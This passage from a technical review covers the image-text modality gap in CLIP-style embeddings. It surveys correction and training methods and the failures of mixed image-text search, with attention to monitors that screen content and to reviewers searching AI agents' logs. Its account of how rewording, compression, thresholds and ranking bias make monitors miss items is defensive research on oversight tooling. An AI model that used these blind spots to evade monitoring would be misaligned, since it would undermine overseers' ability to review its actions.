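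Rephrasing matters most for a monitor that stores its concepts as text. According to Chowers and colleagues, changing only the caption template, for example from "a photo of a dog" to "photograph of the dog", can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. They tested rephrasing on multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct answer with other acceptable answers and drawing new wrong answers at random. Accuracy on the new answers rose considerably as the gap closed, while accuracy on the original answers did not change.

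Their theorem does not explain this result, because it assumes noise that averages zero and is independent across dimensions. Chowers and colleagues found that rephrasing shifts text embeddings in strongly correlated ways, mostly within the directions where they already vary. The new wrong answers were also different answers rather than rewordings of the old ones. The experiment is encouraging, but a test that rephrases a fixed set of concepts would be closer to how a monitor is used.

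### Why the two results are compatible

Sato and colleagues found that closing the gap can badly damage classification, and Chowers and colleagues found that it need not change classification at all. Both can be right because they move the embeddings along different vectors. Split the gap vector into g′, which is orthogonal to all differences between the class texts, and a remainder r that lies in the directions where they vary. The difference in class bias between classes c and k is then

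$$\beta_c-\beta_k=-g\cdot(y_c-y_k)=-r\cdot(y_c-y_k)$$

The vector g′ no longer appears. Before rescaling, all the harm that Sato and colleagues describe comes from r, the part the projection discards.

Chowers and colleagues also found that moving texts along the whole of g had an inconsistent effect on accuracy, so the experiments agree where they overlap. The approximate version of their method keeps a small part of r and loses a little accuracy.

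### Tests before correcting a monitor

An operator whose monitor only ranks items of one modality has little reason to correct the gap for accuracy, and more reason to correct it for stability under compression or rewording. A monitor that compares scores across modalities may need a correction regardless. The operator can check most of the risks before applying one.

The class biases are the easiest to check, because they require only the two means and the concept texts. If λ times the spread of β_c is as large as the usual difference between the top two concept scores, a shift will change many decisions. The concepts with the highest β_c are the most likely to produce false matches.

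The next test needs labelled examples from the monitor's own data. The operator should choose the type and strength of correction on one part of these examples and measure its effect on another. The earliest experiments used the same data for both, which can make a correction look better than it is. The operator should count decisions that become right separately from those that become wrong, since many of each can cancel out and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. The operator should also compare errors across groups, because Liang and colleagues found that shifting the embeddings changes how often CLIP gives offensive labels to photographs of faces.

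Counts of predictions per concept can reveal the concentration that Sato and colleagues describe, but only if they are compared with the true frequencies. Harmful content is usually rare, so even a perfect filter would put most items in one class. With CLIPRefine on Caltech101, whose classes are very unequal in size, greater concentration seemed to go with higher accuracy, at a correlation of 0.799. After Sato and colleagues divided each class's predictions by its true frequency, the correlation became −0.979.

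To test stability, the operator can reword each concept in several ways, apply the compression the finished system will use, and count how many decisions change. The operator still needs to compare the changed decisions with the labels, because a stable monitor can be wrong.

Finally, every threshold needs refitting. The following average scores are estimates based on CLIP's average similarities on MSCOCO:

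| Correction | Unrelated image and text | Image and its own caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Full shift, then rescaling | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Centring, then rescaling | 0.00 | 0.28 |

A threshold of 0.25 lies between the two averages before correction. After a full shift, it lies far below both, so the filter would flag almost everything. After centring, it is so close to the average matching score that the filter would miss many real matches.

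Shifting the embeddings changes each concept's score by a different amount, so adding one constant to all the old thresholds is not enough. Each concept needs its own threshold, refitted on corrected scores from data that was not used to choose the correction. If false alarms have to be rare, this takes many harmless examples. At a target of one false alarm per thousand harmless images, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten above the right threshold.

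## Reducing the gap during training

Training can close most of the modality gap without the damage caused by fully shifting finished embeddings, because it can rearrange individual images and texts as well as move whole modalities. Researchers have done this by changing the loss, the temperature, the encoders or the last stage of training, and they often report better results on other tasks. But training changes much besides the gap, and controlled comparisons show that much of the gain in retrieval and classification can appear without a smaller gap. There is better evidence that a smaller gap directly helps clustering, where images and texts have to form groups by subject.

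### Adding terms to the loss

CLIP's loss never compares two images or two texts. Fahim and colleagues added a uniformity term that does, together with an alignment term that pulls each image toward its own caption:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|x_i-y_i\|^2\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\exp\left(-2\|x_j-x_k\|^2\right)$$

The uniformity term is low when embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. Fahim and colleagues calculated it for images and texts separately and averaged the two. In another version, they added a cross-modal term that pushes images away from other images' captions.

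They gave OpenAI's CLIP a new final layer with 128 outputs and fine-tuned it on MSCOCO. They fine-tuned a control model the same way, but with the ordinary loss.

| Loss | Distance between means | Accuracy of a linear classifier at telling images from texts | Correct image ranked first | Average zero-shot accuracy, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 100% | 27% | 35% |
| With alignment and uniformity | 0.08 | 73% | 25% | 37% |
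| With the cross-modal term as well | 0.14 | 83% | 27% | 37% |

The gap closed much less on data the models had not trained on, falling from 0.71 to 0.53 and 0.59 on the five classification datasets. The models were also weak, with 13–15% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59% for the original CLIP model of this size.

The largest gain was on SIMAT, a test of arithmetic with embeddings, where the score rose from 36.0 to about 42. The test adds the difference between two text embeddings, such as "cat" minus "dog", to an image embedding and finds the nearest image. Subtracting one text embedding from another cancels any constant offset between the modalities, so removing that offset can't explain the gain. A more even spread of embeddings is a likelier cause.

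### Controlling the temperature and swapping features

A learned temperature falls so quickly that the gap has little time to close. Yaras and colleagues therefore tried keeping the temperature high, either by fixing it or by raising it steadily during training. They also tried swapping features between the image and text embeddings of a matching pair, exchanging the values at each coordinate half the time, in only a fraction of the training steps.

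They trained each version from scratch on MSCOCO three times. The last column below gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 image embeddings, which involves no text.

| Training | Distance between means | Image retrieval | Text retrieval | Image-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned temperature | 0.294 | 68.2 | 78.4 | 65.6 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.669 | 69.9 | 80.7 | 69.4 |
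| Fixed at 0.04 | 0.122 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 62.0 |
| Fixed at 0.07 | 0.033 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 49.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.008 | 24.0 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.088 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 67.5 |
| Swapping in 0.1% of training | 0.225 | 69.7 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
| Swapping in 1% of training | 0.095 | 69.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 |
| Swapping throughout | 0.028 | 47.2 | 53.2 | 39.7 |

The rising temperature worked best. It removed 70% of the gap, gave the highest retrieval scores in the table and slightly improved the image-only classifier. Pushing the gap close to zero harmed retrieval, which collapsed at a temperature of 0.2 and became much worse with constant swapping.

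Slowing the fall of the temperature had little effect on the gap. Making the temperature's learning rate ten times smaller reduced the gap only to 0.268, and using a different formula for the temperature reduced the gap to 0.284.

### Sharing the encoders' weights

In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2025) suspected that separate image and text encoders place their embeddings in separate regions because nothing makes the encoders learn the same function. Their model, AlignCLIP, uses one transformer and one final projection layer for both images and text. Only the first steps, which turn pixels or words into the transformer's input, remain separate.

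AlignCLIP also has a loss that separates images from one another:

$$L_{\text{sep}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(D_{ij}\,x_i\cdot x_j/\tau)}$$

The weight D_ij is one minus the similarity of the two images' captions, as measured by a separate, pretrained sentence encoder. The loss therefore pushes two photographs of dogs apart less strongly than a photograph of a dog and one of a lighthouse. Eslami and de Melo added this loss, multiplied by 0.5, to the contrastive loss and trained every version from scratch on CC12M.

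| Model | Average similarity of MSCOCO pairs | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Flowers-102 | Correct MSCOCO caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 31.4% | 28.1% | 61.6% | 19.9% | 31.4% |
| Shared weights only | 0.62 | 32.1% | 26.4% | 56.9% | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Separation loss only | 0.64 | 32.0% | 31.0% | 61.6% | 20.7% | 33.7% |
| AlignCLIP (both) | 0.67 | 32.8% | 36.5% | 69.4% | 18.8% | 34.0% |

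Extra data cannot explain these differences, because all four models trained on the same pairs. Bringing pairs closer was not enough by itself to improve accuracy. Sharing weights raised the similarity of pairs by 0.15 but lowered accuracy on three of these four classification datasets, and on a fifth dataset, which contains images of cars.

The sentence encoder also adds knowledge that ordinary CLIP training lacks. When Eslami and de Melo removed the weights D_ij, AlignCLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.4% to 64.2%, so about two-thirds of its gain on that dataset depended on the caption similarities.

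### A short extra training stage

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Yamaguchi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models*, proposed a short extra stage, called CLIP-Refine. It makes one pass through 118,000 captioned MSCOCO images on a single GPU. For each pair, it draws a random vector z and pulls both embeddings toward it:

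$$L_{\text{random}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-z\|^2+\|y-z\|^2\right)$$

CLIP-Refine aims to give image and text embeddings the same overall distribution without forcing each image's embedding to coincide with its caption's. To keep the model from losing what it has already learned, CLIP-Refine also trains it on targets that are an equal mix of the correct match and the probabilities the original model assigned.

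Yamaguchi and colleagues tested each part separately. They report the gap on a much smaller scale, apparently as a squared distance averaged over 512 dimensions. If so, their figure for the original CLIP model converts to 0.83, close to the 0.82 measured in 2022. Lower values in the unevenness column mean the embeddings are more evenly spread.

| Extra training | Distance between means (converted) | Unevenness | Average accuracy, 12 datasets |
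|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.090 | 52.7% |
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 1.05 | 0.214 | 45.8% |
| Original model's probabilities only | 0.81 | 0.090 | 52.9% |
| Mixed targets | 0.84 | 0.097 | 53.1% |
| Mixed targets and direct alignment of pairs | 0.29 | 0.117 | 45.6% |
| CLIP-Refine | 0.64 | 0.050 | 54.7% |

Neither more training nor a smaller gap explains the improvement by itself. Training on the same data with the ordinary loss made the model much worse, and direct alignment came closest to closing the gap but had the lowest accuracy.

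Much of the improvement in retrieval came from mixed targets, which didn't narrow the gap. On Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, the correct image was in the top five results 41.0% of the time before the extra stage, 49.1% with mixed targets alone and 49.7% with full CLIP-Refine. For caption search, the figures were 44.6%, 47.7% and 51.5%. The random vectors therefore accounted for little of the gain in image search but over half of the gain in caption search. Because they narrowed the gap and also evened out the embeddings, the experiment doesn't show which of these effects helped.

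CLIP-Refine improved all six models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tried, including SigLIP, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. The choice of training data mattered more, as the smallest model averaged 52.5% accuracy after training on 12 million web pairs and 60.1% after training on 4 million filtered pairs.

### Training on sets of captions

Several captions can describe the same photograph, but the ordinary loss treats each pair separately. *SMA* (Pham, Majee and Iyer, 2026) groups all the captions and altered copies of a photograph into a set. The name stands for Submodular Modality Aligner, after submodular functions, which measure the value of a set so that each added item contributes less as the set grows. In one version, the loss rewards each image for having a close match among the captions in its set, and each caption for having one among the images. It penalises close matches from other sets.

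Pham and colleagues froze two pretrained encoders and trained only a small network that maps their outputs into a shared space. They used about 80,000 MSCOCO images with at least five captions each.

| Loss | Average distance | ImageNet accuracy | Correct Flickr30K caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 22.28 | 20.2% | 53.8% |
| SigLIP's sigmoid loss | 15.40 | 25.0% | 57.7% |
| Set-based, strongest matches | 13.85 | 28.0% | 63.0% |
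| Set-based, balanced coverage | 12.82 | 27.1% | 59.5% |

The set-based losses narrowed the gap but did not make the two modalities fully overlap. Pham and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the part of the loss that keeps mismatched items apart. The distances are far above 2, the maximum between embeddings of length one, so these embeddings must be longer, and a loss could reduce the distances partly by shrinking them. The version with the smaller distance was less accurate on 10 of 14 classification tasks, though it trained with much smaller batches.

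Another approach changes the shape of the embedding space. *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (2026) turns each embedding into a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, like probabilities. This cut the distance between the image and text means by 97–99% on five benchmarks, while retrieval stayed the same or improved. Distances between such lists can be small simply because each number is small. The paper argues that this doesn't explain the reduction, because a relative measure of the gap also improved and the results scaled as expected when the resolution changed.

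### Why clustering can benefit when retrieval does not

Retrieval depends only on the order of the distances between embeddings. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that clustering depends on the distances themselves. Photographs of cats and captions about cats should form one group, for example, but the modality gap separates them.

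Suppose that every image has an offset of g/2 and every text an offset of −g/2, at right angles to the content. In a class with equal numbers of images and texts, the average squared distance from the class centre is then

$$S+\tfrac{1}{4}\|g\|^2$$

where S is the value without a gap. The gap widens every class by the same amount but does not move the class centres farther apart. A clustering algorithm that minimises these distances may therefore gain more by separating images from texts than by separating cats from dogs. (Grassucci and colleagues' own derivation moves both modalities in the same direction, which would not create a gap, but opposite shifts lead to the conclusion they want.)

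In the most direct test, Grassucci and colleagues shifted the embeddings of a CLIP-style model for MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 video clips with sound and captions, without retraining the model. They scored clustering with the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when each cluster contains one class and each class falls into one cluster. Closing the gap raised the V-measure by 17.5 points and left retrieval almost unchanged. Widening the gap lowered the V-measure.

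They also designed a loss to close the gap during training. It combines the contrastive loss with the alignment term that Fahim and colleagues used and a uniformity term that spreads out the midpoints of matching pairs. Because it acts on midpoints, the uniformity term can separate different subjects without pulling an image away from its caption.

The experiments covered four datasets. CIFAR-10 paired photographs with class names, and AV-MNIST combined written digits, spoken digits and text labels. For clustering on MSCOCO, Grassucci and colleagues used only images with a single object. Neighbour accuracy is the share of items classified correctly from their nearest neighbours.

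| Dataset | Training | Distance between means | Correct match ranked first | V-measure | Neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Learned temperature | 0.86 | 82.0% | 67.0 | 81.2% |
| | Fixed temperature | 0.14 | 82.1% | 67.6 | 81.9% |
| | New loss | 0.09 | 82.4% | 67.9 | 82.4% |
| MSCOCO | Learned temperature | 0.47 | 74.6% | 13.0 | 26.3% |
| | Fixed temperature | 0.12 | 73.2% | 13.0 | 31.0% |
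| | New loss | 0.03 | 70.3% | 23.6 | 36.4% |
| AV-MNIST | Learned temperature | 0.20 | 87.1% | 77.6 | 87.0% |
| | Fixed temperature | 0.24 | 84.1% | 73.8 | 85.0% |
| | New loss | 0.09 | 88.7% | 82.7 | 89.2% |
| MSR-VTT | Learned temperature | 0.29 | 34.2% | 23.3 | 52.9% |
| | Fixed temperature | 0.19 | 34.8% | 31.3 | 55.7% |
| | New loss | 0.07 | 32.8% | 32.1 | 58.0% |

The new loss gave the best clustering on every dataset, while retrieval improved on two and worsened on two. The size of the gap does not explain all of these results. According to the formula, the harm depends on the squared gap, but fixing the temperature on MSCOCO reduced the squared gap by over 90% without changing the V-measure. The V-measure improved only in the last step, when the new loss also changed how the embeddings were spread. On CIFAR-10, closing nearly all of the gap added less than one point.

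The benefit also shrank on unfamiliar data. When Grassucci and colleagues tested the MSCOCO models on ten classes from Open Images, the model trained with the new loss had a V-measure of 17.2, against 16.7 for the model with a learned temperature. The model with a fixed temperature scored 13.5, even though its gap was smaller than the learned-temperature model's.

Systems that combine the embeddings in a further network gained more. When such a network was tested on MSCOCO, the new loss raised the share of correct matches ranked first from 72.5% to 77.3%. It also raised the CIDEr score for generated captions, which measures agreement with human-written ones, from 153.2 to 160.9.

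### Separating the smaller gap from other changes

In some training experiments, text retrieval improved while the gap barely changed or grew. When Yaras and colleagues swapped whole embeddings instead of single coordinates, the gap fell only from 0.294 to 0.289, but text retrieval rose from 78.4 to 80.6, more than with any of the coordinate swaps. Alternating the temperature between 0.01 and 0.02 nearly doubled the gap, to 0.541, and raised text retrieval to 82.0.

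A smaller gap may still have helped in their best runs. As they raised the final temperature of the schedule from 0.02 to 0.05, the gap fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and text retrieval rose from 82.9 to 85.3. But the temperature also changes how strongly the loss concentrates on near misses, so raising it could have improved retrieval directly.

The spread of the embeddings affects retrieval even when the gap barely changes. Grassucci and colleagues trained a smaller MSCOCO model with and without the term that spreads out midpoints. Removing the term only reduced the gap from 0.09 to 0.08, but the correct image came first 30.9% of the time instead of 37.5%. Matching pairs were closer together without the term, but so were all the other embeddings.

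For classification and retrieval, a developer should therefore compare any gap-closing method with the same training without the part that closes the gap. For clustering, shifting the finished embeddings is a better first test, because it takes less compute than training with the new loss and improved the V-measure on MSR-VTT by about twice as much.

### The case for keeping the gap

If an image's embedding had to match its caption's exactly, it would lose every detail the caption leaves out. Eslami and de Melo cite a 2023 result by Jiang and colleagues that formalizes this argument. It shows that exact alignment is suboptimal for downstream tasks because prediction error then cannot fall below a bound that depends on how much the information in the two modalities differs.

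When Yaras and colleagues raised the fixed temperature from 0.01 to 0.07, the gap shrank and text retrieval improved slightly, but the accuracy of an image-only classifier fell from 69.4% to 49.6%. A monitor that classifies images without comparing them with text could therefore lose accuracy without benefiting from the smaller gap.

This drop in accuracy is avoidable, at least for broad categories. The rising temperature left a gap of only 0.088 and kept the classifier's accuracy at 67.5%. Grassucci and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on the video, text and audio embeddings of MSR-VTT, and accuracy was about the same with the new loss function as with a learned temperature. That test used 20 broad categories, so it could have missed a loss of finer detail.

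Other researchers have designed the space so that matching images and text don't need to be close. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method by Ramasinghe and colleagues that works in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This makes room for hierarchies, in which a few general concepts branch into many specific ones. The method's loss compares angles, so it can match an image with its text while leaving the gap in place.

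## Searching a mixture of images and text

A reviewer reconstructing what an AI agent did may need to search logs that contain both screenshots and text. If the system ranks all results for a query in one list, the modality gap can push relevant screenshots below unrelated text. The studies below measured this problem on search benchmarks made from scientific articles, news photographs, charts and slides. They show how the failure arises, but not how often it would happen in real monitoring logs.

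### The same words as text and as screenshots

Li and colleagues designed an experiment in which only the modality of a document changes. They took two collections of medical and scientific texts, rendered each document as a screenshot, and used the screenshot in place of the text with a chosen probability. If modality had no effect on the scores, search would work equally well for every mixture.

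CLIP's NDCG@10 was 0.22 when every document was text, 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, and 0.36 when all of them were. The last score shows that CLIP can rank screenshots well when there are no text documents, so the low score at 99% comes from the few remaining texts. One of the collections, NFCorpus, has 3,633 documents, so keeping 1% as text leaves about 36, enough to fill the top ten for every query.

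To test whether a penalty on screenshots could explain the curve, Li and colleagues ran a simulation in which every screenshot had a similarity of zero. This put the screenshots at the bottom of the ranking and produced a curve that closely matched CLIP's. The simulation does not show what causes the penalty, because anything that favours text over screenshots would produce a similar curve.

Centring provides more direct evidence, since it flattened the curve and improved the results for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues replaced captions with photographs, video or audio, and when the queries were images instead of text. The results with image queries suggest that the scores favour the query's own modality rather than text in general.

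Sharma and Saxena tested the direction of the gap itself. They put images and texts in one index and counted only the item paired with the query in the other modality as relevant. The table gives the average NDCG@10 over 48 combinations of model, dataset, query modality and mixture.

| Change to the embeddings | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 |
| Remove random directions | 0.0002 |
| Remove the direction of second-greatest variation | 0.0013 |
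| Remove the main gap direction | 0.2160 |
| Centre each modality | 0.2417 |

Only the changes that act on the gap made a real difference, which is strong evidence that the gap causes the low score in CLIP and SigLIP. But the near-zero score exaggerates the practical problem, because items in the query's own modality could not count as relevant. On Li and colleagues' more realistic benchmark, removing the gap direction raised the score from 0.454 to 0.661, and centring raised it to 0.689.

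### Items that contain both an image and text

A log entry may hold a screenshot together with a message. In the weighted sum that represents such an item, α is the share given to the text embedding y, and the rest goes to the image embedding x:

$$e=\alpha\,y+(1-\alpha)\,x$$

Li and colleagues tested different values of α on collections in which every item had both an image and text. With the original embeddings, search usually worked best when α was 0 or 1, which means using only the image or only the text. After centring, search worked best with a mixture of the two.

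Li and colleagues attribute this to the gap, because the sum can land in a region that represents neither part well. However, a constant offset does not fully explain it. All items in the test have the same α, so the two means add the same amount to every item's score before rescaling. Centring must therefore help by removing the bias in the query or by changing how rescaling affects individual items.

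The offset matters when the list also contains single images and single texts. Based on CLIP's averages on MSCOCO, an unrelated item that combines a photograph and its caption in equal parts scores about 0.41 for a text query, compared with 0.51 for an unrelated text and 0.30 for a matching photograph. Image-only items are therefore the most likely to be missing from the results.

### GR-CLIP and MixBench

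GR-CLIP, Li and colleagues' centring method, uses separate mean embeddings for queries, document texts and images. Queries have their own mean because they are usually shorter than documents and are often phrased as questions. For an item with both text and an image, GR-CLIP subtracts the text and image means in the same proportions used to combine the two embeddings.

To test the correction, Li and colleagues built MixBench from four datasets. It contains equal numbers of images, texts and items with both. These are the average NDCG@10 scores over the four datasets:

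| Model | Original | With GR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.446 | 0.593 |
| CLIP, large | 0.479 | 0.631 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.537 | 0.624 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.553 | 0.660 |
| SigLIP | 0.408 | 0.672 |

SigLIP gained the most, 26 points on a scale of 100, and went from the lowest score to the highest. The better of two versions of VLM2Vec, an embedding model built from a generative vision-language model, scored 0.633.

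Li and colleagues computed each mean from about 10,000 examples, drawn from the training portions of several datasets, including those in MixBench. An operator would have to collect comparable samples from the logs. Li and colleagues also computed a separate mean for screenshots from 2,500 examples. A log that mixes screenshots, photographs and scanned pages may therefore need more than one image mean, and the system would have to identify each image's type.

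### Irrelevant text and irrelevant images

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, tested whether newer search models have the same weakness. They had a generative model write a detailed description and a short summary of each image in collections of charts and slides. Each document could then appear as the description, the original image, or the image with its summary.

As text replaced more of the images, performance fell and then recovered in a V-shaped curve. This happened with both CLIP-type models and embedding models built from generative vision-language models. Documents that combined an image with its summary did not cause the same drop, and adding more of them made the drop smaller.

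In another test, Sun and colleagues kept all the original documents as images and added irrelevant material from Wikipedia. Adding images did little harm, but adding the same number of text passages sharply reduced retrieval performance, so the larger number of candidates can't explain the decline. The passages may have been more confusing than the images, however, because a Wikipedia passage can share words with the query, while a typical Wikipedia image may look quite unlike a chart or slide.

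Sun and colleagues also counted how often an irrelevant text outscored the relevant document. For the embedding model UniME-Phi3.5-V, this happened for 52.6% of queries whose relevant document was an image and 18.8% of those whose relevant document was text. For Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small, the figures were 53.2% and 12.8%. For CLIP and SigLIP2, it happened for nearly every query whose relevant document was an image.

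The largest comparison used six benchmarks of document images. The table gives average NDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Single collections, images only | Mixed collection | Mixed collection, with GR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 40.9 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 36.0 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 51.4 | 42.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 | not tested |

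Part of the drop occurred because Sun and colleagues also merged the six benchmarks for the mixed collection, so the search for each query included similar pages from the other five. But the V-shaped curves come from single benchmarks of fixed size, so mixing modalities hurts retrieval even without the merger.

The drop also depends on the kind of image. On a merged collection of photographs and text based on MixBench, CLIP ViT-L/14's score fell from 69.3 to 38.0 and recovered to 60.6 with GR-CLIP, while Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B's score rose from 66.6 to 73.7. Sun and colleagues suggest that written descriptions are easier to match with a typed query than photographs are, so replacing some photographs with text can make the search easier.

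### Training a model to compare modalities

Sun and colleagues' own remedy, Trident, changes the model instead of correcting its finished embeddings. During training, each query comes with three correct answers, which are the text, image and combined versions of the same document. All three compete with the wrong documents in one softmax. If p_m is the probability of version m, the loss for a query is

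$$L=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m}\log p_m=-\log\rho+D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,r)+\log 3$$

Here ρ is the total probability of the three correct versions, r gives each version's share of that total, and u gives each a share of one third. The term −log ρ is small when the wrong documents receive little probability. The D_KL term measures how far the shares are from equal.

Suppose the text version has a probability of 0.6, the combined version 0.2 and the image 0.1, which gives a loss of 1.47. If each had a probability of 0.3, the total would still be 0.9, but the loss would fall to 1.20. Training therefore raises the image's score relative to the text's, even though the model already separates correct documents from wrong ones.

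The softmax has to be shared between images and texts for training to correct an advantage for text. If each modality had its own softmax, adding 0.3 to the score of every text would leave the loss unchanged. In a shared softmax, the same change lowers the probabilities of the images, which affects the loss.

Sun and colleagues applied Trident to Jina-CLIP-v2 and Qwen3-VL-2B, a generative model. The "balanced data only" column gives results for models they trained on the same three versions of each document but without the new loss.

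| Mixed collection of document images | Existing embedding model | Balanced data only | Full Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 42.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 40.1 | 66.4 | 73.9 |

The Qwen model's score on the single collections also rose, from 77.6 to 80.5. Irrelevant text outscored the relevant document for 10.4% of queries when that document was text and for 11.8% when it was an image, so the large difference between modalities had nearly disappeared.

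Most of the gain came from the training data. The new loss added only 0.4 points for Jina and 7.5 of the 33.8 points for Qwen. Like the tests, the training set consisted of questions about documents, and the same generative model wrote the descriptions for both. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this similarity in task and description style. When Sun and colleagues trained on photographs instead and tested on the merged MixBench collection, Jina's score still rose from 56.4 to 70.5, but Qwen's rose only about three points.

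Trident also gives a rough idea of how much harm the merger did. The Trident version of Qwen lost 6.6 points between the single and mixed collections, whereas the existing embedding model lost 37.5, so the merger probably explains only a small part of the larger drop. The comparison is inexact because replacing images with descriptions can also make documents easier to find. The Trident version of Jina scored higher on the mixed collection than on the single ones.

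When Sun and colleagues added a strong penalty for differences in the three versions' similarity to the query, retrieval became slightly worse. An image can contain details that its description leaves out, so the best scores for the two need not be identical.

### Whether a learned preference or the gap is to blame

Sun and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not the geometric modality gap, but a modality preference internal to the model". They point out that a uniform offset cancels when all the candidates have the same modality. The algebra of the similarity score shows that it does not cancel in a mixed list, so this argument does not rule out the gap as a cause.

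The results with GR-CLIP are more relevant. Centring recovered about 69% of the performance CLIP lost between the single and mixed collections, but only 36% of what SigLIP2 lost. Irrelevant texts still often outscored relevant images, so something other than the measured offset must be involved. It need not be a learned preference, because centring doesn't remove differences in shape between the image and text distributions. It also leaves part of the offset if the means come from different data.

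Sun and colleagues tested only text queries, so a general preference for text would produce the same failures as a preference for the query's own modality. Image queries can separate the two explanations, because a general preference for text would help them retrieve relevant texts. In Sharma and Saxena's experiment, half of the combinations used image queries whose only relevant items were texts. The average score over all combinations was 0.0002, so the image queries must have failed almost completely too. For CLIP and SigLIP, this result fits the modality gap much better than a general preference for text.

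The evidence of learned preferences is stronger in models that developers have trained further for search. In *MM-Embed*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained several models on the same search tasks, then gave them MSCOCO captions with an instruction to find an image. A CLIP-based model ranked an image first 92.6% of the time. A generative model whose language component had earlier training in text search did so only 42.1% of the time, and most of its wrong first results were relevant texts.

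Another generative model from the same study, without the earlier text-search training, ranked an image first 91.0% of the time. That training is therefore a likely source of the bias. Lin and colleagues then trained the biased model further, using as negative examples the items of the wrong modality that it had ranked above the correct answer. Afterwards its first result was always an image, and the correct image came first 49.8% of the time, up from 14.1%.

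Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2022) show in *Universal Vision-Language Dense Retrieval* that training can create a preference for either images or text. They fine-tuned a CLIP-based search model using wrong answers that an earlier version had ranked highly. They measured search performance with MRR@10, which is higher when the first relevant result appears nearer the top.

| Modality of the wrong answers in training | Share of images in the top ten | MRR@10 |
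|---|---|---|
| Text only | 91.7% | 36.3 |
| Images only | 2.0% | 33.5 |
| One of each | 49.1% | 62.3 |

About half of the questions in the training data needed an image. When all the wrong answers were texts, the model could lower its loss by moving every query away from text. Plots of the embeddings showed the queries gathered near the images in that case, and near the texts when all the wrong answers were images.

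After balanced training, images and texts still occupied separate areas of the embedding space, but queries lay closer to the modality that could answer them. A learned preference for one modality can therefore appear as a shift in where the queries lie, and mixed search can work well despite some separation. The image items in this experiment included captions, however, so the result is weaker evidence about screenshots with no accompanying text.

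Sun and colleagues' claim is too broad, because changing the gap direction in CLIP and SigLIP changes the ranking. The claim is more plausible for embedding models built from generative models, but Sun and colleagues did not test centring on these models, and Sharma and Saxena limit their account to CLIP and SigLIP. It is still unknown how much of the text preference in models built from generative models comes from an offset between the image and text means.

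### Relevant images that never appear

A search system returns a full list of results even when it has missed the best evidence. In one MixBench example, the query described a former police officer putting his head in his hands after a not-guilty verdict. CLIP's top five results were all texts, and three were about other court cases. GR-CLIP ranked the correct photograph first. A reviewer who saw only CLIP's list could reasonably conclude that the collection contained no such photograph.

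A high similarity score in a mixed list may reflect a shared modality more than a shared subject, so the scores are not a reliable way to spot wrong results. For the query "A woman in a room with a cat", CLIP's first result was a description of a kitchen with no woman or cat, at a similarity of 0.504. After centring, the correct item came first with a score of only 0.301.

The omission can carry over into automated summaries. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes its answer from the items a search returns. In *UniversalRAG*, Yeo, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 queries from each of their benchmarks, some of which needed images or video. The embedding model VLM2Vec-V2 retrieved only text, and another, GME, retrieved mostly text.

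Yeo and colleagues give an example of how this can affect an answer. Asked how many statues of people stand on a monument in Michigan, a model answered eight when given only a text passage, six when given only a photograph, and nine, the correct answer, when given both. Nothing in the answer of eight indicates that a photograph was missing.

Retrieving words to describe an image avoids competition between modalities because every candidate is text. Searching each modality separately also avoids it. Yeo and colleagues do this with a router, a model that decides which collections to search for each query. With their best router, the top five results contained 44.8% of the relevant items, compared with 4.1% for VLM2Vec-V2 on a single index. But that router's accuracy fell from 96% on familiar benchmarks to 71% on unfamiliar ones, and a wrong choice can again leave all the images out of the results.

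*AMES* (2026) describes a system that searches every modality and adjusts the scores before combining them. If a document scores s, and the scores in its modality have median M and median absolute deviation D, its adjusted score is

$$z=\frac{s-M}{D}$$

D measures how widely the scores are spread. Adding a constant to all the image scores raises their median by the same amount, so the constant cancels. The drawback is that an image can have a high adjusted score only because the other images match even less well.

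Separate lists of images and texts take longer to read than a single ranking, but they are safer when a reviewer must not miss a screenshot. An operator can also repeat Li and colleagues' experiment on real logs by rendering some known messages as screenshots and searching for both versions. If the screenshots rank far below the same messages as text, the system probably ranks other relevant images too low as well.

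## Explaining images and vision models with words

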